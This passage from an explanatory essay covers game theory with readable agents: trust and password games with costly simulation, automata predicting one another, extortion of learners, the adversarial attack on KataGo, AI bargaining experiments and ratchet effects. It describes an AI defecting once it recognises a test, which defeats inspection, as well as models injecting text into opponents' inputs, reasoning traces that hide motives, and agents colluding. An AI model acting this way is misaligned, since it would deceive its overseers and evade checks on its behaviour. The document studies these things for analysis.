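If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice expects 25 − 125d from trusting blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 from checking. These are equal when d = 7/100, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. In a thousand such deals, Bobble would cooperate in 930, Alice would catch it defecting in about 58, and she would lose her savings in about 12. On average, Alice gains 16.25 and Bobble gains 25. Both would get 0 if she couldn't read the code.

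The same calculation works for other costs:

| Cost of checking | Bobble defects | Alice checks | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | At least 20% | Never | 0 | 0 |

When checking costs less, Bobble defects less often, but Alice checks at the same rate. Her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble earns 25 at any checking cost below 20, so it has a strong reason to make its code readable but little reason to reduce the cost of reading it any further.

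The old equilibrium without trade also survives. If Alice thinks Bobble will cooperate less than 28% of the time, checking isn't worth $7,000 to her, and she walks out as before. A subsidy for checking would remove this equilibrium, because Alice would then always check and Bobble would always cooperate. In chicken and the commitment game a subsidy could hurt the reader, but here it helps both sides. (It may be hard to arrange. As Kovařík and colleagues note in their 2024 sequel, a client whom the owner pays to check will be tempted to check carelessly and keep the money.)

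In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to what they call generalised trust games. A game qualifies if letting the readable player commit to an action, which the reader sees before choosing, would always leave both players strictly better off than in any equilibrium of the original game. Alice's game qualifies, since Bobble would commit to cooperating and both would get 25. The commitment game doesn't, because the reader's payoff falls from 2 to 1. They prove that in any generalised trust game, except when there are certain ties in the reader's payoffs, a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

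Alice meets Bobble only once, so in this model she has no chance to check it less as she gets to know it. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) studies repeated games in which a player gives up some payoff to monitor the other, and treats trust as a habit of monitoring less. Strategies with this habit evolved in a wide range of games, and they increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was large.

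### Reading a password

Reading has the opposite effect in the business partnership from the section on matching pennies, where one partner, Bob, protects the profit from the other, Alice, with a password. Each earns 100 if Alice leaves the money alone. If she guesses the password, she gets 200 and Bob gets −10. If she guesses wrong, she gets −999 and Bob gets 123. The extra 23 is for schadenfreude, and the paper cites a psychological study on it. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so Alice never guesses blindly.

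When simulation is free, Bob refuses the partnership and both get 0. If simulation has a small cost, he occasionally accepts. Bob is indifferent between accepting and refusing if Alice simulates with probability 10/11, since 100 × 1/11 − 10 × 10/11 = 0. Stealing gains Alice 100, so at a cost of c she is indifferent between simulating and not simulating if Bob accepts with probability c/100. At a cost of 5, he accepts 5% of the time, and Alice averages 5 while Bob averages 0.

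Alice's average payoff equals her simulation cost, so she would be better off if simulation cost more. Once the cost passes 100, stealing is no longer profitable and both players get their full 100.

Bob could avoid the problem by letting Alice read only part of his procedure. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* notes that a person can show they have no plans to betray someone without giving away the password to their bank account. Bobble also shared only part of its code. But Bob would need a way to separate the part that decides whether to cooperate from the part that holds the secret.

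### When the reader sees only the policy

In the 2024 sequel, the reader learns the program's policy but not its random draw, which is more realistic if the program has private randomness. This keeps Bob's password safe but makes the simplest trust game unworkable.

In the sequel's version, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and a robot acts for him. If the robot cooperates, each gets 20. If it defects, Alice gets −100 and Bob gets 100. Alice can simulate the robot at a cost of 2. If the simulation showed her the result of the robot's random draw, the game would work much as it did with Bobble. Bob's robot would defect 2% of the time, Alice would simulate it with probability 0.8, and on average Alice would get 17.6 and Bob 20.

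If Alice can see only the policy, Bob can submit a robot that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice will still trust it after reading its code, since she expects 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8. If the robot cooperates 85% of the time, she expects 2 from trusting it, which just covers the cost of reading. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so she will trust any robot that gives her an expected payoff of at least 0. This requires a cooperation rate p with 20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0, so p must be at least 5/6, or about 83%.

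A robot that cooperates 5/6 of the time earns Bob 33.3 if Alice trusts it, while a fully cooperative one earns him 20, so Bob has no reason to submit anything more cooperative. Alice can predict this. Reading the code would cost her 2 and lead to a deal worth nothing to her, so she doesn't read it. Knowing his code won't be read, Bob has no reason to cooperate at all, so Alice walks out.

Private randomness protected the readable player in matching pennies, but here it deprives Bob of the 20 he would have earned if Alice could see the draw. If he could prove to her that his robots have no source of randomness, she could work out their action from their policy, and she and Bob could trade again.

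### Trusting a little

Alice can rescue the deal if she has a way to trust Bob partially. Suppose she can register the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. She earns less there, but the robot can't steal as much. Alice's payoff again comes first in each cell:

| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

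The robot can't detect whether Alice has chosen full or partial trust. Bob can still lower its cooperation rate, p, below 100%, but not as far as before. Full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust only if 20p − 100(1 − p) is at least 10p − 25(1 − p), which requires p to be at least 75/85, or about 88%. At that rate Bob earns 29.4 from full trust. If he lowers the rate further, a reader will switch to partial trust, which earns him less than half as much.

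At the 88% rate, Alice expects about 5.9 from trusting the robot, so she can still gain after the cost of reading its code. In equilibrium, when reading costs 2, Bob tries to cheat her 8% of the time by sending a robot that always defects. Alice reads the code 31% of the time, then either trusts the robot fully or walks out. The rest of the time, she trusts it partially without reading. On average, she gets 3.4 and Bob gets 17.2.

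Partial trust helps only if it has a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here Alice risks 25 to gain 10, instead of 100 to gain 20. If she had to risk 50 to gain 10, she would do just as well tossing a coin between full trust and walking out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that policy reading helps both players in a broad class of games with several levels of trust, if at least one level has a better ratio than full trust and the readable player gains enough from full trust.

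Alice's gain also depends on the robot not seeing her choice. If it could see it, Bob could have it always defect against partial trust and cooperate 5/6 of the time with full trust. Partial trust would then be worth −25 to Alice and full trust 0, so she would be no better off than at the start.

This is an example of a more general theorem in the sequel. Suppose the readable player observes the reader's action before responding, and never picks a response when another would be better for both. Then the option to read its policy never creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to those of the original game. The readable player can threaten to respond harshly to every action but one, and respond to that one just well enough for the reader to choose it. The reader then gets no more than it could have guaranteed itself without reading, so it has no reason to read the policy. A program that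 adjusts to its customer's choices can therefore be harder to trust than one that can't observe them.

Reading the policy can also help when the players have to coordinate. In one of the sequel's examples, Alice and Bob each pick one of two projects at the same time. If they pick different ones, both get 0. If they pick the same one, they play a trust game in which Alice can guarantee herself 10 in project A or 9 in project B. Each can also stay out and get 1, and both do so if Alice can't read the robot's policy. If she can, Bob will again leave her with no more than her guarantee, but she has to pick the same project as the robot to get it, so the policy is worth reading. When reading lowers her payoff by 0.9, Bob sends a robot for project A 90% of the time and one for project B the other 10%, because project B lets him cheat slightly more often. Alice reads the policy nearly every time,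 and she averages 9 while Bob averages about 21.7.

### Policy or draw

The table below lists the payoffs in the three main games at a simulation cost of 2, with the reader's payoff first. It omits the no-trade equilibrium when a game also has one with trade.

| Game | No reading | Reading the policy | Reading the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game from the sequel | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 |
| The same, with partial trust | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 | 17.6, 20 |
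| Password game | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 2, 0 |

Whether it is better for Alice to read Bob's draw or only his policy depends on the game. In the trust games, Bob wants Alice to see his draw, but in the password game that leaves them both worse off. The sequel combines the two problems by adding a password to the partial-trust game and letting Bob refuse to take part. If Alice can read the draw, she can steal whatever he earns, so he refuses. If she can read only the policy, the password is safe and they can trade as in the second row. This proves that in some games, reading the policy creates an equilibrium that is better for both players and reading the draw does not.

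### Neither free nor too expensive

In some games, both players do best when one can read the other's choice for a moderate price. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which either player can walk out and get 0. If both stay, Bob chooses between two games. In the first, an unfair guessing game, he thinks of a number, and Alice wins 150 from him if she reads his choice but almost certainly loses 150 to him if she doesn't. In the second, the password game, they earn 100 each if Alice doesn't steal from Bob.

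If Alice can't read Bob's choice, he would pick the guessing game, so she walks out and both get 0. If she can read it for free, he would lose the guessing game and would also lose his money in the partnership, so he walks out and both again get 0.

Now suppose reading costs 101. Alice would lose money by reading just to steal 100, but reading can be worthwhile if it turns a loss of 150 into a gain of 150. She has to decide whether to read before she knows which game Bob has picked, and if she finds the password she uses it. In equilibrium, Bob chooses the partnership 99.5% of the time and Alice reads his choice a quarter of the time. She averages about 99 and Bob averages 75, counting his payoff as roughly zero when she steals from him. With these payoffs, any reading cost between 100 and 180 would give both of them a profit.

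Bob would even benefit from a harsher penalty in the guessing game. If he lost 350 instead of 150 when she read his number, she would need to read it only one time in eight to deter him. She would then steal from him less often, and his average would rise to 87.5.

An owner who wants to use this effect has to know the game well, because Alice would steal at a cost of 90 and walk out at 190. There is no quick way to tell in general whether reading helps, though the 2023 paper shows that games with cheap simulation are often easy to solve. If no two payoffs are equal, each player in such a game either picks one action or mixes two, as Alice and Bobble do.

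### Fake code and recognisable tests

All these results assume that the program Alice reads is the one she will deal with. This assumption fails if the code is fake, if the owner changes it after the inspection, or if the AI recognises the test.

In Bobble's game, the AI only has to recognise more than one test in six for inspection to stop deterring defection. Suppose the AI recognises a test with probability r and cooperates whenever it does. Even if Alice checks every time, an AI that otherwise defects will get past her with probability r and earn Bobble 150r on average, which is more than the 25 from cooperating if r is above 1/6. Alice should then walk out. The same threshold applies if r is instead the probability that the owner can swap the code after inspection without getting caught.

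Below the threshold, the deal is still possible, but on worse terms. If the AI recognises one test in ten, Alice has to check about 93% of the time instead of 83%, and Bobble defects in 7.8% of deals instead of 7%.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* considers whether anyone could build a test that an AI agent can't recognise. This should be possible in principle, because the agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits and a tester can supply the same bits. Whether it is possible in practice depends on how much contact with the outside world the task requires. In an easy case, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does. They send programs to a trusted third party, who runs them on her own computer and donates the amounts they output. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so if her computer is secure, they cannot distinguish a test from the real donation.

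If the programs had to make the donations from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Alice has the same difficulty with Bobble's AI, which has to handle her savings.

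## Stronger agents that predict weaker ones

When two agents both publish their code, the stronger one may be the only one with enough computing power to work out what the other's code will do. It may not even need the code, because it can also learn to predict the weaker agent by playing against it.

### How much larger the predictor has to be

Game theorists have studied this with finite automata, which are simple programs for playing repeated games. An automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the next state depends on the current one and what the opponent just did. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, needs two states.

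Suppose two players each secretly choose a finite automaton to play repeated matching pennies. The weaker player's automaton can have up to n states, and the stronger player's can have more. Each player's payoff is the average over an unlimited number of rounds. Theorems in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) imply that the stronger player wins essentially every round if its automaton is large enough. But if the automaton's size is only polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰, the stronger player's advantage vanishes as n grows.

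The winning automaton in Ben-Porath's proof contains a counterstrategy for every possible opponent and uses the early rounds to find out which one it is facing. This takes many states, since there are about 10²³ ways to build a ten-state automaton for matching pennies. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) reduces the number of states needed against an n-state opponent to about 2ⁿ, or roughly a thousand for n = 10, because a player can predict an automaton without knowing all of it.

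*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that 2ⁿ is also roughly the minimum needed. The stronger player guesses the weaker one's next n or so moves at random. The guess is right only about once in 2ⁿ tries, but one success is enough, because an n-state automaton must have been in some state twice after more than n rounds. If the stronger player keeps repeating the moves it made between those two visits, the automaton repeats the same loop forever and loses every round.

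The weaker player protects itself by choosing its automaton at random. In Ben-Porath's proof for matching pennies, the player in effect tosses a coin n times before the game and builds an automaton that plays the resulting sequence over and over. An automaton's only memory is its current state, so an opponent would need about 2ⁿ states to remember n coin tosses.

This protection disappears if the stronger player can read the finished automaton. Ben-Porath shows that the stronger player then needs only n states, one for each state of the weaker automaton, each playing the best response. With n = 20, an opponent who can read the automaton needs 20 states instead of about a million. The weaker player has made the same mistake as the owner of Rock-bot, who randomized before the program was read.

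Even without reading, an opponent can become "exponentially larger" with little extra memory, because each added bit doubles its number of states. An opponent with a million states has only 20 bits of memory and can't store much of a random loop of 1,000 moves, but one with a little over 125 bytes could record the whole loop and play it back. On ordinary computers, then, the weaker player should keep drawing new random bits during the game.

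The stronger player also needs enough rounds. If the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds, a stronger player that is large enough wins nearly all of them. Neyman conjectured that in much shorter games the weaker player is safe against an opponent of any size.

### When the stronger player has to adapt

In games that aren't zero-sum, a simple player can profit from facing an opponent that can work out its strategy. Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality* (1989), study a player limited to finite automata against one with no limits. In a repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player can hold any automaton down to the payoff the automaton could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In other games, the unlimited player has a strategy that is best against every automaton that can get from any of its states to any other. The limited player can sometimes use this to blackmail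 the unlimited one.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. A four-state automaton could alternate between cooperating and defecting as long as its opponent always cooperates. If the opponent defects, the automaton defects until the opponent has cooperated twice, and then starts again.

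An opponent who goes along with this gets 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5. Defecting whenever the automaton cooperates gives 4, 0, 0, an average of 1.33, and always defecting gives 1. So the best response is to go along, and the automaton averages 3.5. More computing power only helps the opponent find this response sooner. As in chicken, the opponent would do better if the automaton's owner believed that the opponent never adapted.

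### Extorting a player that learns

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found a way to do this without any prediction. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, they proved that one player in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, using a strategy that remembers only the previous round. Some of these strategies are extortionate, meaning that they secure the larger share of any gains from cooperation.

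With the payoffs above, one such strategy is to cooperate with probability 0.6 if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise to defect. A player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 and gives the other player 3. So each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 and the extorter gains 3. The extorter then cooperates with probability 0.6, so on average it loses 0.6 and the opponent gains 1.8. The opponent's net gain is 0.8 and the extorter's is 2.4, three times as much.

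| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's average payoff | Extorter's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Always | 1.8 | 3.4 |

A program that gradually shifts towards whatever scores higher will end up in the bottom row, with 1.8 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The extorter only has to know that the program learns. (Sellers can similarly take advantage of buyers that learn.) If the program instead refuses to cooperate on these terms, extortion earns only 1, and an extorter that knows the program will refuse would do better to offer a fair deal. Two extorters playing each other also get only 1 each, because each cooperates 60% as often as the other and cooperation dies out.

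Extortion works on people too, at least under some conditions. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs. The extortionate program did better than a generous one when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps the subjects saw little point in punishing a computer to change its behavior.

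A player may not realise that its opponent is extorting it, because an extortionate strategy is defined by its exact cooperation probabilities and the player sees only the moves. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a method for detecting extortion.

### The attack on KataGo

In zero-sum games, a player can safely publish its policy if the policy is optimal. But nobody knows the optimal policy for a game as complicated as Go. A Go program can be much better than any human and still make mistakes that someone with a copy of it can find.

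In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position, but their attack didn't use the weights directly. The network was fixed, so it couldn't learn from its defeats.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacking program, called the adversary, played against KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with random weights and played first against older, weaker versions of KataGo, which were available because KataGo's entire training history is public.

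The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When KataGo used a very small search of eight steps (called visits) per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. It rose to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search as well as its network. This more accurate simulation multiplied the computation needed by the size of KataGo's search.

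The researchers then fixed the passing problem and repeated the attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo searched with 10 million visits per move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

As in rock-paper-scissors, both adversaries beat KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat both adversaries. The adversaries are bad at Go in general and have only learned to bring about the situations that KataGo misjudges.

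Discovering the ring attack required access to KataGo, but using the attack did not. The adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against, and human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Keeping an agent's weights secret may therefore help little if the agent shares its flaws with a public one.

### Later defences

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the retrained KataGo and introduced two other defences. The original adversary could no longer beat the retrained KataGo, but after further training against it, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same attack.

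The first defence they developed themselves alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table shows how some of the new attacks did against each defence. The last figure comes from *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
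| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences made some attacks harder, and extra search sometimes helped a great deal, as the last two rows show. But the attackers still had the advantage of acting after the defenders had fixed the network, and they needed to find only one remaining flaw. The separately trained ring attack used less than 5% of the defence's compute.

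The other defence was a Go program that used a transformer instead of the original type of neural network. It also lost to ring attacks, so the original network type can't be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs are vulnerable because they learn only from self-play. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that these rings rarely come up when the program plays itself. Human novices, by contrast, can learn to defend against the attack from a simple explanation.

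In the summer of 2026, the KataGo project switched to transformer networks, which are stronger than its earlier ones. The tests by Tseng and colleagues predate these networks, but their results give little reason to think that the switch alone will remove the flaw. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing messy, stupid-looking moves, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). A month earlier, the leading professional Shin Jin-seo had become the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, in which he received a two-stone head start, as 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

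### Stronger and weaker bargainers

A stronger agent can also do better without reading anything. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude models interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. AI agents then negotiated for them, with no human involvement until it was time to exchange the goods.

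Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

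The employees with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. In 28 coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

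No agent in Project Deal read another's code, weights or instructions, so the price differences show an effect of capability, not transparency. The experiment did not measure how much more Opus would have gained if it could have inspected Haiku.

### Language models that read each other

*RevengeBench* (2026) tests what reading an opponent's code adds by keeping the players the same and changing only what the reader sees. A language model writes and revises a program to beat a fixed opponent, given either the rules alone, the rules and a reconstruction of the opponent's code based on its behaviour, or the rules and the real code. The instructions discourage tricks that would work only against that exact program. This makes the test a fairer measure of understanding, but it probably understates what a determined attacker could gain from a fixed target like KataGo.

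Language models already have some of the skill this takes, as the code-reading tests in the first section showed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs for open-source games, telling them to maximise their payoff and, in some cases, to do so cooperatively or deceptively. But some of the programs were deceptive, so a weaker agent may have to read code written to mislead it.

A model that can read its opponent may not choose to. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play games against copies of themselves and left two files within their reach. One revealed the opponent's system prompt (its standing instructions), and the other let a player insert text into the opponent's input. How often the models used these files varied widely by model and game. Telling a model that its opponent was very weak or cutting-edge made little difference for most of them.

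A model may also learn about its opponent without using that knowledge well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) compares language models' beliefs about the other side in a negotiation to the concessions the models make, and argues that having such beliefs doesn't amount to negotiating strategically.

When two agents can each read the other's decision procedure, better information may lead to more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues gave simple programs partial information about each other and found that the programs cooperated more as the information improved. They expect the same of advanced language models, and note that cooperation between agents can also mean collusion against everyone else.

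A language model's written reasoning may not reveal its whole decision procedure. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compared what models wrote while playing repeated games with the activity inside their networks. Motives such as a fear of exploitation or punishment were sometimes missing from the text but detectable in the early and middle layers. An opponent who could run the weights and inspect that activity might therefore detect fears that an opponent who saw only the text would miss.

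## Buyers and workers whose valuations become known

A seller can learn how much a buyer will pay from his purchases, without seeing his code. If he accepts a high price today, she knows she can ask for it again tomorrow. Similarly, an employer who sees a worker have a good month learns that the worker can meet a higher target. Someone who reveals a high valuation or a low cost early on faces worse terms later, and so has a reason to hide it. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

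*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) describes firms in a planned economy that underproduce so that the planner won't give them harder targets. Laffont and Tirole (1988) study a regulator and a firm, and *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies a seller and a buyer in a long relationship. In each case the problem arises because the party who learns something can't credibly promise not to use it.

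### A sale in two periods

Suppose a seller offers a service in each of two periods, and it costs her nothing to provide. The service is worth either 10 or 4 per period to the buyer, with equal probability, and only he knows which. In each period the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Both give the second period half the weight of the first.

If the seller can read the buyer's value, she charges exactly that value, and he gains nothing from the trade. She expects 7 in the first period and half that in the second, for a total of 10.5.

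If the seller can't read the buyer's decision procedure, a high-value buyer has to consider what his answer will reveal. If he buys at a price that a low-value buyer would refuse, she charges him 10 in the second period, which leaves him no gain. If he refuses, she takes him for a low-value buyer and charges 4, so he gains 6, which is worth 3 to him in the first period. He therefore reveals his value only if the first purchase gains him at least 3, which means a price of 7 or less.

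At a first price of 7, the seller gets 7 + 5 = 12 from a high-value buyer and 2 from a low-value one, an average of 7. No other first price does better. At 4, both kinds of buyer accept, so she learns nothing and expects 6.5. Above 7, the high-value buyer can't accept more than a third of the time in equilibrium. If he accepted more often, a refusal would persuade her to cut her next price to one a low-value buyer would pay, and he would rather wait for that. She therefore expects less than 4.2 from any first price above 7.

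The seller could earn more by committing to a price of 10 in both periods. Refusing to buy would no longer get anyone a discount, so the high-value buyer would pay 10 twice, and the seller's expected earnings would be 7.5.

| | Seller's expected payoff | What a high-value buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| She can read his value | 10.5 | 0 |
| She can't read it, but can bind herself to a price of 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
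| She can do neither | 7 | 3 |

Secrecy is therefore worth 3 to the high-value buyer, but only because the seller can't commit in advance. Her inability to commit costs her 0.5. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* reaches the same conclusion in another two-period model, where buyers turn down prices they would otherwise accept and the seller would do better if she could commit to ignoring what she learns.

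A long-term contract may not bind the seller. If the buyer refuses to pay 10 per period, she will be tempted to offer him the second period at 4, and he has no reason to object. A high-value buyer who expects this will also refuse unless the contract costs him 12 or less in total, and at 12 she is back to an average of 7. This is why Hart and Tirole treat contracts that the two sides can renegotiate as a separate case.

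The buyer is less willing to reveal his valuation when the future matters more. If the second period counted as much as the first, he would reveal it only at a price of 4 or less. If the second period counted for more, the price would have to be below 4. Low-value buyers would then accept too, so a purchase would no longer reveal anything. Laffont and Tirole find a stronger result in their model, where no first-period scheme gets every type of firm to reveal itself. When the regulator is only slightly unsure of the firm's ability, many types behave alike even under the best scheme.

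The outcome depends on what the seller reads. The high-value buyer in the first row of the table loses because the seller learns his value and he will still accept any price up to it. If she read a program bound to refuse any price above 4, she would have to charge 4, and the buyer would keep 6 in the first period and 3 in the second. Schelling's house buyer made a bet that worked in much the same way, even though the seller knew what the house was worth to him.

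### Workers who hold back

In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2008) tested the theory on 159 people in France. Some played firms that rented out a food stand on campus, and others played talented workers who ran the stand. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce. In the first stage, the rent was low for everyone. A talented worker earned 35 from high output, or 22.5 from matching a less talented worker's low output. The firm saw the output but not the talent, and then chose a low or high rent for a second stage that was twice as long. In that stage, a talented worker could earn 70 at the low rent but only 34 at the high rent.

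Talented workers held back 4% of the time when the game had no second stage and 62% of the time when it had one. Firms charged the high rent in 92% of cases after high output and in 12% after low output, so a worker who held back could expect about 88 over the two stages, compared with about 72 for one who didn't. Subjects needed some practice to learn that holding back earned more. The share who held back was 48% in the first five rounds and between 63% and 68% later on, and four of the 14 talented workers never did.

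Competition nearly eliminated the effect. When two firms bid for each worker, talented workers produced high output on all 180 occasions, and in 97% of cases at least one firm then offered them the low rent. When there were two workers for each firm, talented workers held back only 12% of the time because showing talent helped them keep a contract, but the firms that learned of it charged the high rent 94% of the time. A readable agent may therefore lose little by being read if it can deal with someone else, but one that needs the deal may have to reveal itself and accept worse terms.

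*Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2018) reports an experiment with a real work task that also found strong evidence that people hold back when the employer evaluates them individually. There was very little holding back when the employer evaluated only the group, since each worker could leave that sacrifice to the others, but it returned when the workers could talk to each other.

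The best field evidence comes from CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) uses a 2016 reorganisation that took away many supervisors' freedom to set sales goals. Before the change, some supervisors raised a salesperson's goal sharply after a good month, while others hardly raised it. Afterwards, a published formula set everyone's goal: 25% of the previous month's sales, 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier.

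When the reorganisation reduced ratcheting by one standard deviation, sales rose by an average of 19%. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from an average amount to a lot. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that sales would rise by 34% to 39% if the company eliminated ratcheting, but they treat this as an upper bound because no firm can credibly promise never to look at past results.

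The formula still ratchets. Its weights add up to 1, so a hundred extra crates sold this month add a hundred crates to future goals, half of them a year from now. Salespeople sold 8% less per day after reaching 80% of their monthly goal, and 27% less after passing 120%. Commissions stop rising at 125%, which may explain some of the slowdown past 120%. *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, an earlier field experiment with 53 of the company's salespeople, found that those who expected heavy ratcheting responded to changed goals in the opposite direction from those who expected none.

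Workers do not always notice that their current speed reveals how fast they can work. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports a trial of 1,294 new warehouse workers, some of whom were randomly assigned to a bonus scheme that used their current speed to set later targets. The researchers estimated that fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5%, but these workers slowed down by a statistically insignificant 0.1%. In a second trial, with 1,447 workers over ten months, workers on the scheme slowed down by only 1%.

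Abeler and colleagues blame the complexity of the scheme. In online experiments with the same workforce, people reacted much more strongly to a simpler version, and 44% mentioned the effect on later targets when they described the best strategy, against 19% with the complex one. The ratchet effect depends on workers understanding that their employer learns from their output and will use it to set later targets. An agent that doesn't understand this reveals the information, and its employer gets the effort without raising its pay.

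### Buyers whose learning rule is known

A seller can also profit from knowing how a buyer learns, even if she doesn't know what the item is worth to him in a given round. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider a buyer who gets a new value each round and leaves his bidding to an algorithm. His regret is the difference between what he earned and what he would have earned by using the best single bid throughout. Many such algorithms aim to be "no-regret", which means that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

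This case is realistic. Braverman and colleagues cite an earlier study of advertisers on the search engine Bing, whose bids mostly looked like no-regret learning. Search engines rarely publish how they set their minimum prices.

The standard no-regret rules, such as EXP3, Multiplicative Weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, also almost never choose a bid whose total payoff so far is far below the best bid's. Braverman and colleagues call such rules mean-based. A mean-based buyer will keep making a bid that used to be profitable long after it has started to lose him money.

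Suppose the item is worth $0.25 to the buyer in half of all rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, and there are 1,200 rounds. The best fixed price brings the seller about $300. She can do better by giving the item away to anyone who bids $1 for the first 600 rounds, then charging the full $1 for the other 600. The buyer's algorithm keeps a separate record for each value:

| Value in the round | Rounds with this value | What the algorithm does | Buyer's total gain |
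|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 300 | Bids $1 to the end | $150 |
| $0.50 | 300 | Bids $1 to the end | 0 |
| $0.25 | 600 | Bids $1 until about round 800 | 0 |

At a value of $0.50, the buyer gains 50 cents each time he gets the item free and loses 50 cents each time he pays. His record stays positive until the very end, so he keeps buying. At a value of $0.25, he loses 75 cents per purchase and uses up his earlier gains by round 800. The seller collects $400 in total: $200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and $200 after that, when he buys half the time.

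By adding more bid levels and timing the free and expensive stretches to match, the seller can get arbitrarily close to the item's average value, which is $600 here. Braverman and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind works for every distribution of values. The seller can set it before the first round and doesn't need to observe the buyer.

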